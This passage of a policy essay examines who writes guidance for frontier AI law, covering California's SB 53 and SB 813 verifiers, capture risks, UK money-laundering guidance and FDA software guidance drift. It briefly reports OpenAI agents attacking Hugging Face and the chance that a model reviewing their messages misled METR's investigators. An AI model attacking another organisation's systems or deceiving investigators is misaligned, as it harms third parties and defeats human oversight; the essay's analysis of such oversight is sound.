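Custom is only evidence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of these two tugs responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. The court could reach that conclusion because radios were cheap and plainly useful. It would be harder to show that every AI developer should be using a safety test that none has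 adopted and whose value experts dispute.

Common practice can be lax, as the Security Rule shows. In a 2021 survey that HHS cites, only half of the healthcare cybersecurity staff who responded said that their organisations encrypted data in transit throughout the enterprise, although both the rule and federal guidance had covered such encryption for years. A court that judged organisations by common practice might have found nothing unusual about one that lacked enterprise-wide encryption.

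SB 53 also gives custom an official role. A large developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national standards and best practices (MultiState, 2025). With only a handful of leading companies, best practices may be little more than what those companies already do, and a single developer that drops a test can noticeably change the average. Curl suggests that the agency in charge of SB 243 publish acceptable error rates, and expects courts to give the agency's guidance greater weight. The agency might first need to hire technologists who can judge when the whole industry is doing too little.

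## Who writes the guidance, and how capture arises

An agency without its own technologists will probably rely on people close to the developers, whether it hires technologists or lets somebody else draft its guidance. Few people outside the leading companies have tested an unreleased frontier model, and most of those who have needed a developer's permission. The people best able to explain what a safety duty requires therefore often have a stake in the answer.

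### Six possible authors

Guidance works best when its author understands the technology, can revise the text quickly, doesn't depend on the companies being regulated, and has enough legal authority for courts to take the guidance into account. None of the likely authors has all four advantages.

| Author | Example | Expertise | Speed | Independence from developers | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
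| Regulator with rulemaking power | New York's new AI office | Must hire it | Slow for regulations, faster for informal guidance | High | High |
| Government AI institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | High on testing | Fast | Fairly high, but needs their cooperation | None of its own |
| Convened expert group | Chairs of the EU code | High | Under a year | Depends on who is appointed | Comes from whoever approves the text |
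| Standards body | European committee JTC 21 | Broad | Years | Mixed | High once the EU accepts a standard |
| Industry association | Frontier Model Forum | Very high | Fast if members agree | Low | None |
| Private verifier | METR | High in a few organisations | Fast | Depends on who pays | Depends on the law |

New York's office will have the clearest authority, because it can issue regulations as well as explain them. Large developers must pay its running costs, but they can't take their money elsewhere if they dislike a decision. But its parent department regulates banks and insurers, so the office will have to compete with AI companies for technical staff.

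The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the technical staff but can't make rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have such a center write guidelines and voluntary standards and license private verifiers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A government institute can come under political pressure even if it is independent of AI companies.

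Expert groups can work quickly. The independent chairs of the EU's code finished it in under ten months. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group in 2024 that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June, and the legislature based SB 53 on its recommendations. But such groups usually disband when they finish, which leaves nobody responsible for updating the text. The EU now also has a standing panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers.

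Standards bodies draw on far more people. The California Chamber of Commerce praised them for convening thousands of experts over many years, but frontier AI guidance can't wait that long. JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, and the EU later postponed the rules those standards were meant to support.

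The Frontier Model Forum can draw on its members' safety staff, but guidance that every member accepts will rarely require any member to do much more than it already does. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for leading developers to start writing standards together "with or without government support" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane added that such standards should complement binding law, not replace it.

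Governments can combine these advantages by letting one body draft the guidance and another approve it. British financial firms have worked under such an arrangement for decades.

### Britain's money-laundering guidance

Staff at a British bank can commit a crime by failing to report a customer they suspect of laundering money. The law leaves much of the detail open, such as how thoroughly a bank should check a new customer's identity. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, or JMLSG, writes the main guidance for the financial industry. It is a private body made up of trade associations, so its guidance can't bind anyone by itself, but it submits the guidance to the Treasury for approval.

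Approval gives the guidance legal weight. When a court decides whether someone committed certain money-laundering offences, it must consider whether they followed the relevant approved guidance. A cashier who followed it and still missed a criminal can cite this in their defence. LSAG, which writes similar guidance for lawyers, lists provisions to this effect in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the Terrorism Act 2000 and the 2017 money-laundering regulations. The guidance has less legal force than Britain's approved codes on workplace safety, which can shift the burden of proof.

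The Treasury doesn't always approve guidance unchanged. Notices reproduced in Comsure's *JMLSG Other helpful material* (2017) show that JMLSG published new guidance in June 2017 and proposed further revisions that November, partly because of the Treasury's comments. Firms could use the new text immediately, but the older version kept its legal status until a minister approved the replacement.

The arrangement has lasted. *How Money-Laundering-Deterrence Regulations Are Applied in the UK* notes that JMLSG is older than the FSA, and JMLSG has also outlasted the FSA. Its guidance has been extended to new technology. In mid-2020 JMLSG published a section on businesses that exchange or store cryptoassets, and it later announced that the Treasury had approved the section.

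Approval can be slow, however. In October 2023, Plenitude's *JMLSG Approval on Material Published in the Last Twelve Months* (2023) reported that the Treasury had approved changes dating back to August 2022, about 14 months earlier. In May 2025, Comsure's *HM Treasury has now formally approved the outstanding JMLSG Guidance* (2025) reported that the Treasury had approved a paragraph about 21 months after its publication in July 2023. Under that paragraph, dealing with a customer remotely may be no riskier than meeting them, provided the bank has appropriate controls. A bank that relied on it in early 2024 was following the industry's latest advice, but no court had to take that advice into account.

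Approved guidance also doesn't guarantee good conduct. In December 2021 a court fined NatWest about £264 million for failing to monitor a commercial customer properly, according to Kingsley Napley's *Proceeds of Crime Newsletter* (2025). The FCA, which doesn't write the industry's guidance, brought the case. Britain therefore has three separate bodies for drafting, approval and enforcement, and a bank can't escape prosecution just by persuading its trade association to write lenient advice.

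The trade associations also had reasons to write useful guidance. One member of JMLSG, the British Bankers' Association, represented banks that had billions of pounds at stake when they fought the FSA over payment protection insurance. Most banks gain far less from a customer's money laundering, and their staff risk prosecution, so they want clear instructions. But checks on customers cost money, and an industry author may underestimate how many are needed.

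Frontier AI developers could draft guidance for a state to approve in the same way. They would want certainty too, but strict guidance could delay a product worth billions. The Treasury can ask an established financial regulator whether a proposed check is adequate, while California would have to find people able to question the developers' draft. Developers could also release and replace several generations of models during a 21-month delay.

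### California's verification organisations

Private verifiers can end up writing guidance even when the law only requires them to check compliance. An independent verification organisation is a private body that the state designates to assess AI models or developers for safety. California created a system for designating these organisations through SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026.

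The versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers repeatedly changed their minds about who should be in charge. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers considerable protection against lawsuits, because if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

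By January 2026 lawmakers had dropped that presumption and given a new AI Standards and Safety Commission the job of designating verifiers. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that verifiers could adapt faster than fixed regulations and compared the scheme with private standard-setting in accounting. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed a wide range of opponents, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a group representing consumers' lawyers.

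The June version gave the commission an even larger role. Its seven members would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It also complained that the bill didn't specify whether the standards were binding or whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, worried that the governor would appoint too many of the members.

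Under the final law, which has no commission, California's Government Operations Agency designates the verifiers and sets the criteria for choosing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their technical expertise, independence and handling of conflicts of interest, and must write procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

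SB 813 gave the agency until January 1, 2028, to do this. On September 18, 2026, nine days after signing the law, California Governor Newsom moved the deadline up to May 1, 2027, in *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order followed the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, reported that it also revived ideas from a tougher bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

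The agency's criteria will cover who may verify an AI model, but not necessarily how safe the model must be. Each verifier proposes its own tests, metrics and methods when it applies for designation. One verifier might accept a week of attempts to draw out a dangerous ability, while another might insist on a month. If the agency designated both, a developer could choose between them. The standards the commission would have written might have prevented this, but the commission would have needed expertise the state didn't have.

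SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Developers get much less protection than the early version offered, so they have less reason to take part.

That could change, because Newsom's order asked officials to consider requiring outside verification of developers' frameworks, under standards that a verification organisation had judged adequate. If California adopted that wording, private verifiers would approve the standards as well as apply them. They would decide much of what SB 53 requires in practice, and the state would control those requirements mainly by choosing the verifiers.

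### When developers pay their verifiers

SB 813 lets a verifier take payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment is at a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result. This stops the developer from paying extra for a favourable report, but after an unfavourable one it can still hire a different verifier the next year.

Suppose a verifier has five clients that each pay it $2 million a year. Losing one would cost it a fifth of its income, and with so few frontier developers, it might not find a replacement. An accounting firm with a thousand similar clients would lose only 0.1% of its income by losing one. The verifier might protect its income without lying, by describing a serious weakness as an area for improvement.

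Job offers create a similar temptation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version expressly bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. But it adds a general ban on interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence, and regulators could interpret that ban strictly.

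A recent investigation shows how hard independence can be to achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so METR used an OpenAI model to read them. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

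None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong, and METR published the doubts about its own method. But an investigator with its own money could have checked the results with another company's model. A government could afford this. CAISI's $15 million budget would cover about 37 sets of credits like these, though buying that many would leave nothing for staff.

Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, as the Assembly Committee's analysis describes. Under pooled funding, each developer might pay $2 million into a common fund, and a public body would assign the verifiers. A developer could no longer punish a critical verifier by taking its business elsewhere. Verifiers would have a reason to please the public body, but that body wouldn't be seeking approval for a model of its own.

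Anthropic also proposed that evaluators see unredacted safety reports and be free to publish their disagreements with the developer, apart from confidential details. Access matters as much as payment, because a verifier with secure funding but no access would have to rely on what the developer chose to reveal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

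### How capture happens

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gave the classic economic explanation of regulatory capture. A small industry can gain a lot from favourable regulation, so it organises to get it, while the cost is spread across a large public. Suppose a lenient rule saves each of five developers $50 million a year and costs 300 million people $1 each. The public loses $300 million and the developers gain only $250 million, but few people will contact a regulator over $1. If the harm is instead a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe, people are even less likely to notice it.

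Capture can occur without bribery or bad faith. An agency writing guidance on how long developers should try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities before release might have no figures of its own and ask the developers. They may truthfully answer that they normally spend two weeks, but that figure reflects what was convenient for them as well as what was safe. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 also places trust in developers because they hold much of the relevant expertise.

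The agency then proposes four weeks and invites comments. Five developers send detailed estimates of what the delay would cost, along with technical objections that take officials a month to check. A small charity supports the proposal but sends just two pages, because its only AI specialist is also working on three other consultations. The officials read everything fairly, but nearly all the evidence they receive favours a shorter period, and they settle on three weeks.

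An official who writes guidance may later take a job at a developer, and the agency may hire a replacement from another developer. Such moves are common in a small field. By the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their report on SB 53, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of their advisory group to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and California needs people who understand the technology. But an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to antagonise it.

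The replacement in the example has spent years at a company where two weeks of testing was normal, and sincerely believes three weeks is cautious. This shared outlook is harder to regulate than job offers, because everyone is acting on their own judgement. Ford had the same worry about financial regulators.

Outside evaluators can acquire the same outlook. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who wants to prevent human extinction from superintelligence, argues that the AI safety community's evaluation work has ended up helping the companies. Evaluators can reply that the public would know less about dangerous models without their work. Both may be right, since an evaluation can reveal a danger and also make the company that allowed it look responsible.

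### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). In 15 of the interviews, experts said industry shapes policy through agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Seven mentioned officials' deference to people with high status in the industry.

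These numbers come from only 17 experts, and they show which channels those experts worry about, not how often the channels work or how much they have changed any law. Still, the interviews suggest that watching for lobbying alone would miss much of the problem. The experts were mainly concerned that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

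Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, studied the membership of JTC 21 in *Bias baked in* (2025) and found that 55% of the 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. With the German group LobbyControl, it then examined the drafting of the EU's code of practice in *Coded for privileged access* (2025). They found that model developers had been invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most of the roughly 1,000 participants had far fewer opportunities to influence the text.

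Both processes can be defended. In JTC 21, national standards bodies vote on the final text, so a company with four members on the committee doesn't get four votes. A standard also creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission accepts it. The AI Act itself gives developers a special role in drawing up a code. The AI Office may invite them to take part, while civil society and others may "support the process". Officials also had a practical reason to talk to developers separately, because only developers could explain whether a proposed measure would work inside their companies.

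These replies don't fully answer the campaigners. Working groups settle much of a standard's content before anyone votes, and the people who can afford to attend have the most influence there. Unequal access can also be harmful even when it has a legal basis. But it doesn't prove capture. The chairs kept control of the code's text, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the result didn't suit every company. To show capture, a researcher would have to identify a change the companies wanted, trace it through the drafts, and explain why it left the public worse off.

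### OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53

A company can benefit from supporting regulation, though capture is easiest to suspect when a company opposes it. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

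The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's request followed the attack on Hugging Face, which fell outside California's reporting rules. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. In August 2025, it had warned Newsom that large firms could absorb the cost of regulation but young companies often could not. 김 (2026) reported in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave a large sum to a political group that opposed a patchwork of state AI laws.

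Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, used OpenAI's old argument against its new position. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals. He accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary.

How much the new duties would protect incumbents from competition depends on which companies they covered. SB 53's revenue threshold already exempts most start-ups from its heaviest duties, and an amendment with the same threshold would exempt them from the new ones. Lehane wrote in September that frontier safety requirements should apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and should not entrench incumbents. If the duties were limited in this way, the cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest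 competitors. OpenAI had already paid for many of the safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays", so it would gain if a law made its rivals pay for them too.

But a company that sincerely wanted safer AI would also want its rivals to bear those costs, because otherwise careful companies would fall behind. A Google DeepMind employee made a related point to Business Insider, doubting that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. The company's motives therefore don't show whether the amendment was a good idea.

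The proposed wording offers a better test. OpenAI's definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that escaped its developer's control without obtaining anyone's confidential information. Newsom's order, by contrast, asked officials to consider reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". OpenAI may have had good reasons for a narrow definition, since a broad one could give officials too many trivial reports to handle. Still, a company can sincerely want more regulation and also define its scope to suit itself.

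Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's description of its earlier support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the proposal itself because many policymakers hadn't realised that a model could be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, was more critical of the industry's record and pointed out that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

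### Safeguards against capture

Publishing every comment on draft guidance would let outsiders compare what companies asked for with what they got. If an agency cut a testing period from four weeks to three, a journalist could find out who proposed the change and whether anyone offered evidence. SB 813 requires the agency to report its working groups' findings to the legislature, but doesn't require it to publish each participant's submission. Publishing comments also wouldn't reveal what people said in private. RBS's chief executive got the FSA to make changes to its letter, and the public learned of them only from the inquiry after the bank failed.

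Publishing comments does little good if nobody outside the industry has time to write them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same power to take firms to court. The EU does some of this by funding groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment to take part in standard-setting. SB 813 reserves places for AI safety experts in its working groups but does not pay them for their time. Two full-time specialists at $250,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, not much more than the computing credits for METR's investigation.

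Funded participants can be captured too, especially if they hope to work for a developer. A government could reduce that risk by choosing people from different fields, including some with experience of aviation or nuclear safety, and by paying them for a fixed term. They would know less about AI than the developers' engineers at first, but they would be more likely to question practices that people in the industry take for granted.

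Government sign-off is a stronger check, because an official can refuse to approve a text that participants could only criticise. It works only if the official understands the text well enough to object, as the Treasury evidently did in 2017. An official who approves texts without scrutiny makes matters worse by giving the industry's preferences the state's authority. The delays in Britain also suggest requiring approval only for changes that relax the guidance. Stricter guidance could then take effect at once, and a slow official would delay only the changes most likely to favour the companies.

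## How guidance drifts from the law it explains

Even well-written, properly approved guidance can drift from the law within a few years, changing how the law works in practice without a vote in the legislature. New officials may rewrite the guidance. Firms and inspectors may start to treat optional advice as compulsory. An agency may publish so many explanations that a broad duty becomes a set of detailed rules, or it may fail to update its guidance as the technology changes.

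### Four readings of one statute

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some software for doctors out of the legal definition of a medical device. This matters to software companies because many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The Act covers clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals diagnose or treat patients. Such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

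- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA has explained these criteria in two drafts, a final text and a revision. The explanations differ considerably, for example in how they treat software that suggests one kind of chemotherapy to a doctor.

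The FDA's first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), listed almost exactly this product among those that were not devices. Its example was software that suggested a platinum-based drug for patients with a BRCA gene mutation, in line with the drug's official labelling. The doctor also had to be able to understand the sources and reach the same recommendation independently.

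The second draft added a risk test. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Overhauls its Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support CDS Software* (2019) explains that the FDA borrowed it from an international framework after comments on the first draft. Under that framework, risk depends on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software "informs" a decision, "drives" it, or itself diagnoses or treats. According to Hogan Lovells (2019), the FDA now counted software as decision support only if it informed a decision. The maker of the chemotherapy software could argue that its suggestion only informed the decision because the doctor could check it, while the FDA could answer that naming a single cancer drug drove the decision.

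The number of options mattered more in the final text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Software that gave a specific treatment "output or directive" failed the third criterion, so a program that named one chemotherapy drug was a device, but a program that listed several approved drugs could still avoid regulation. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it thought was more likely with one answer than with a list.

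The FDA revised this text in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions criterion by criterion. Software that names a single option still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

| Version | Status of software that suggests one chemotherapy drug |
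|---|---|
| 2017 draft | Not a device, if the suggestion matches the drug's labelling and the doctor can check it |
| 2019 draft | Depends partly on whether it informs the doctor's decision or drives it |
| 2022 final text | A device |
| 2026 revision | Still a device, but the FDA will not enforce the requirements if no other treatment is appropriate |

A company that designed its product around the 2017 draft might have had to add more options or seek permission in 2022, and might have needed to do neither in 2026. Its position is also less secure now than under the first draft's reading because, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion from a product or a whole category if it later decides that controls are necessary.

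Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the latest changes incremental. That is fair for the overall framework, but the changes could determine whether a particular product needs permission. They also leave new gaps. The FDA will not enforce the requirements for a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA did not explain where it draws the line between these two cases.

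### Why firms follow advice they may ignore

None of these four texts was binding. A company could lawfully take another approach if it satisfied the statute, but companies that deal with the FDA seldom feel free to do so. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* explains why, drawing on a 2017 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work.

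Parrillo interviewed 135 people: 48% from industry, 26% from federal agencies, 19% from campaign groups and unions, and 7% from elsewhere. About a quarter were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and another quarter on the FDA. The rest specialised in workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, banking and other health programmes. Because Parrillo found interviewees by asking well-connected people to recommend others, the study can explain how pressure to follow guidance arises but can't measure how common it is.

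The pressure to follow guidance is very strong when a firm needs an agency's approval to sell a product. A former senior FDA official said the two rules for getting a product approved were to "find out what FDA wants" and then "do it and don't argue". A trade association official said that companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance almost without exception.

An agency's power to delay approval can matter as much as its power to refuse it. Carmakers do what the EPA's certification office wants because a delay of a year or two could put them behind a competitor. Paper mills need permits under the same Clean Air Act, but they can resist more because their old permits stay valid while the EPA considers new ones.

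Continuous monitoring works through the relationship between a bank and its examiners. Examiners visit a typical bank about once a year and are at the largest banks year-round. Banking law is so complicated that every bank breaks some rule eventually, so each wants its examiners to believe that it acts in good faith. A former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". When one examiner supported a criticism by citing their own article in a Federal Reserve magazine, the bank didn't object.

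Parrillo found two other sources of pressure. Many firms now employ compliance officers, whose training and careers give them reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator. Firms also fear enforcement, especially when an agency can shut them out of a market. The health department, for example, can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

These pressures are mostly weak at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. It approves nothing in advance, its fines are low, and it has only enough inspectors to visit each employer roughly once a century. A former OSHA official said that the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all", though some large firms followed it closely. OSHA's guidance has much the same legal status as the FDA's, so companies probably respond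 to it differently because of the regulatory system around it.

Agencies can also be reluctant to let firms depart from guidance because, if one firm gets an exception, its competitors complain or ask for the same. Parrillo concluded that officials are rarely trying to evade the procedures for making binding rules. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a study of three federal agencies, gives another reason for this reluctance, which is that guidance must bind an agency's own staff to some extent to manage their decisions. An inspector who must follow a manual will tend to treat it as a requirement, even if a disclaimer on its cover says it is not binding.

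### The pressures on frontier developers

Neither the EU's AI Act nor any state law on frontier AI requires official approval before a release. But the American federal government has delayed releases since June 2026, which gives it much the same power over developers as a formal approval requirement. Suppose that following official advice costs a developer $5 million, while departing from it brings a 10% chance of a two-month delay costing $100 million a month. The expected cost of departing is $20 million, so the developer will follow the advice even if its lawyers are sure that the law doesn't require it. But the federal government hasn't published its criteria, so developers have to guess what would satisfy officials.

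In Europe, the main pressure is likely to come from developers' continuing contact with the AI Office, through Model Reports and the office's questions. Developers' duties are broad enough that most will want the benefit of the doubt at some point. The Commission can also take a model off the market. Parrillo's interviewees thought exclusion frightened firms more than fines did, although a sanction can be so severe that nobody expects an agency to use it. Meta refused to sign the code, which shows that a large company can still resist, but it announced its refusal a year before enforcement began.

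California has none of these mechanisms, so informal guidance from its attorney general would probably have less effect than the EU's code. Guidance could have more effect in Illinois from 2028, because annual auditors will need criteria for assessing developers and may turn official advice into a checklist.

Developers' own specialists could push either way. They may want to stay on good terms with officials, as compliance officers do in banks. But they may also know more than the regulator. Safety staff at some large companies know more than OSHA does, and they can become frustrated with guidance they think is wrong.

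### Too many explanations

Parrillo cites estimates that an agency's guidance can run to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as its regulations. Guidance is easy to issue, each document usually answers a question somebody asked, and officials gain little by withdrawing an old one. *Backdoor rulemaking*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, reports that federal agencies had identified more than 73,000 guidance documents by September 2020. The total later passed 100,000, though some of the growth may reflect better counting, and many of the documents are harmless. The article is about research by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against government overreach.

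Each answer an agency publishes narrows a broad duty slightly. After a few hundred answers, a firm can look up most questions as it would in a rulebook, but nobody has checked that the answers agree with one another. Frontier AI guidance has already begun to build up this way. The EU's code explains the AI Act, and the Commission's October 2026 document explains just one of the ten commitments in the code's safety chapter. Each document helps developers, but if the Commission explained the other nine commitments at similar length, a company might spend more time reconciling documents than examining its model.

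### Fifteen years of guidance on bank models

American banking regulators have had both too much guidance and too little on the risks of banks' mathematical models. Banks use these models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay a loan. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve called its version SR 11-7. A third regulator adopted the guidance in 2017. Officials added a handbook and a statement on models for detecting money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring remained in force.

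Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on this material, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Some banks apparently treated it as binding. In 2025 the OCC saw a need to clarify that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate their models every year.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators withdrew all of these documents and issued a single replacement, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC promises that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". This goes further than the usual disclaimer because it restrains examiners as well as reassuring banks. Parrillo's findings suggest that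 many banks will follow the guidance anyway because they will still want their examiners' trust.

When the regulators updated the guidance after fifteen years, they left out the technology that had changed most, generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks on their own). They called it "novel and rapidly evolving". They reasonably feared giving bad advice too early, and they said they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI. But the omission means that banks have up-to-date official advice on using a conventional statistical model to assess loans, and none on giving the job to an AI agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers have to sort out many of the problems of AI themselves.

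Guidance goes out of date easily because revising it takes staff, reopens old arguments, and has no deadline. Guidance on frontier AI goes out of date sooner because models improve quickly. Suppose that guidance written in January treats a score of 80% on a hacking test as a warning sign because only the most capable model reaches it. If ordinary models score 95% by December, the unchanged threshold no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest.

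### Why rules and principles converge

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave a general explanation for some of these changes in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003). He argued that rules and standards become more alike in use than they look on paper. People who apply a broad standard tend to add rules through precedents and fixed tests, because it is hard to decide every case afresh, while people who apply a precise rule tend to add exceptions when it produces bad results.

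In 2022 the FDA turned one broad criterion, supporting a doctor's decision, into something close to a rule, under which offering the doctor one answer failed and offering a list passed. In 2026 it softened that rule with an exception that requires someone to judge whether only one treatment is appropriate. Courts also tend to turn broad standards into rules. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes several areas in which the US Supreme Court has told lower courts to apply its broad standards directly and not build subsidiary rules under them. The Court probably wouldn't have needed to give that instruction if judges weren't inclined to build such rules.

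The tendency to converge can be weak, as the employers who ignore OSHA's guidance show. The legislature's choice still matters because it affects who writes the details. A legislature that gives frontier developers a broad duty should expect more specific rules to develop under that duty, and should decide in advance who may change them and how.

### When change is justified

Guidance that never changed would defeat much of its purpose. Congress wrote its criteria for medical software years before language models could discuss a patient's treatment with a doctor. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA thought some updates were needed to "adapt to the times". A new elected government may also legitimately change its predecessor's enforcement priorities.

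A change in guidance is adaptation if officials have learned something about the technology or the people who use it, and the new text is still a plausible reading of the law. It is drift if the only thing that has changed is who is in charge.

The FDA's 2022 guidance does better on the first part of this test than on the second. Automation bias is a real concern when doctors use software. But a single recommendation still counts as a recommendation under the statute, and the statute's fourth criterion already addresses overreliance on software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, accused the FDA of adding conditions with no basis in the statute.

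The 2026 revision moved the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, where it fits the statute better. The FDA's reasons for tolerating single answers were weaker. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", which is a policy goal rather than a finding about doctors or software. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why the FDA had chosen enforcement discretion over a broader reading of the criterion. One advantage of discretion is that the FDA could change its policy without claiming that the statute's meaning had changed. That is more candid, but software makers then depend on the next commissioner to keep the policy.

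### Remedies

Expiry dates would help most with guidance that has become outdated. If SR 11-7 had expired every 18 months, regulators would have had to review it about ten times before they replaced it. However, a regulator that missed a deadline would leave firms with no guidance, and a busy one might renew the text without reading it. A better arrangement would put expiry dates only on the parts that become outdated quickly, such as named tests and scores, and keep the old version in force for a few months if its replacement was late.

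Version histories are easy to keep. The FDA filed its 2017 draft and its 2026 revision under the same docket number, so anyone can connect them, but lawyers still had to work out for their clients what had changed. An agency could publish a marked-up comparison showing when each version applied. A developer accused of breaching a duty in March could then show what the official advice was at the time.

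Public comment can improve guidance. When the FDA added its risk categories in 2019, a senior FDA official told commenters on the first draft, "We heard you", according to MobiHealthNews. But nearly five years passed between the first draft and the final text, and the FDA issued its 2026 revision without asking for comments first.

Parrillo's work suggests that public comment matters most when an agency relaxes its guidance. A firm that finds guidance too strict can ask for an exception, but the people the law protects rarely know when a firm is relying on lenient guidance, so they can't object case by case. They need a chance to object before the agency issues that guidance. A regulator of frontier AI could therefore invite public comment, as well as seek official approval, before relaxing its guidance.

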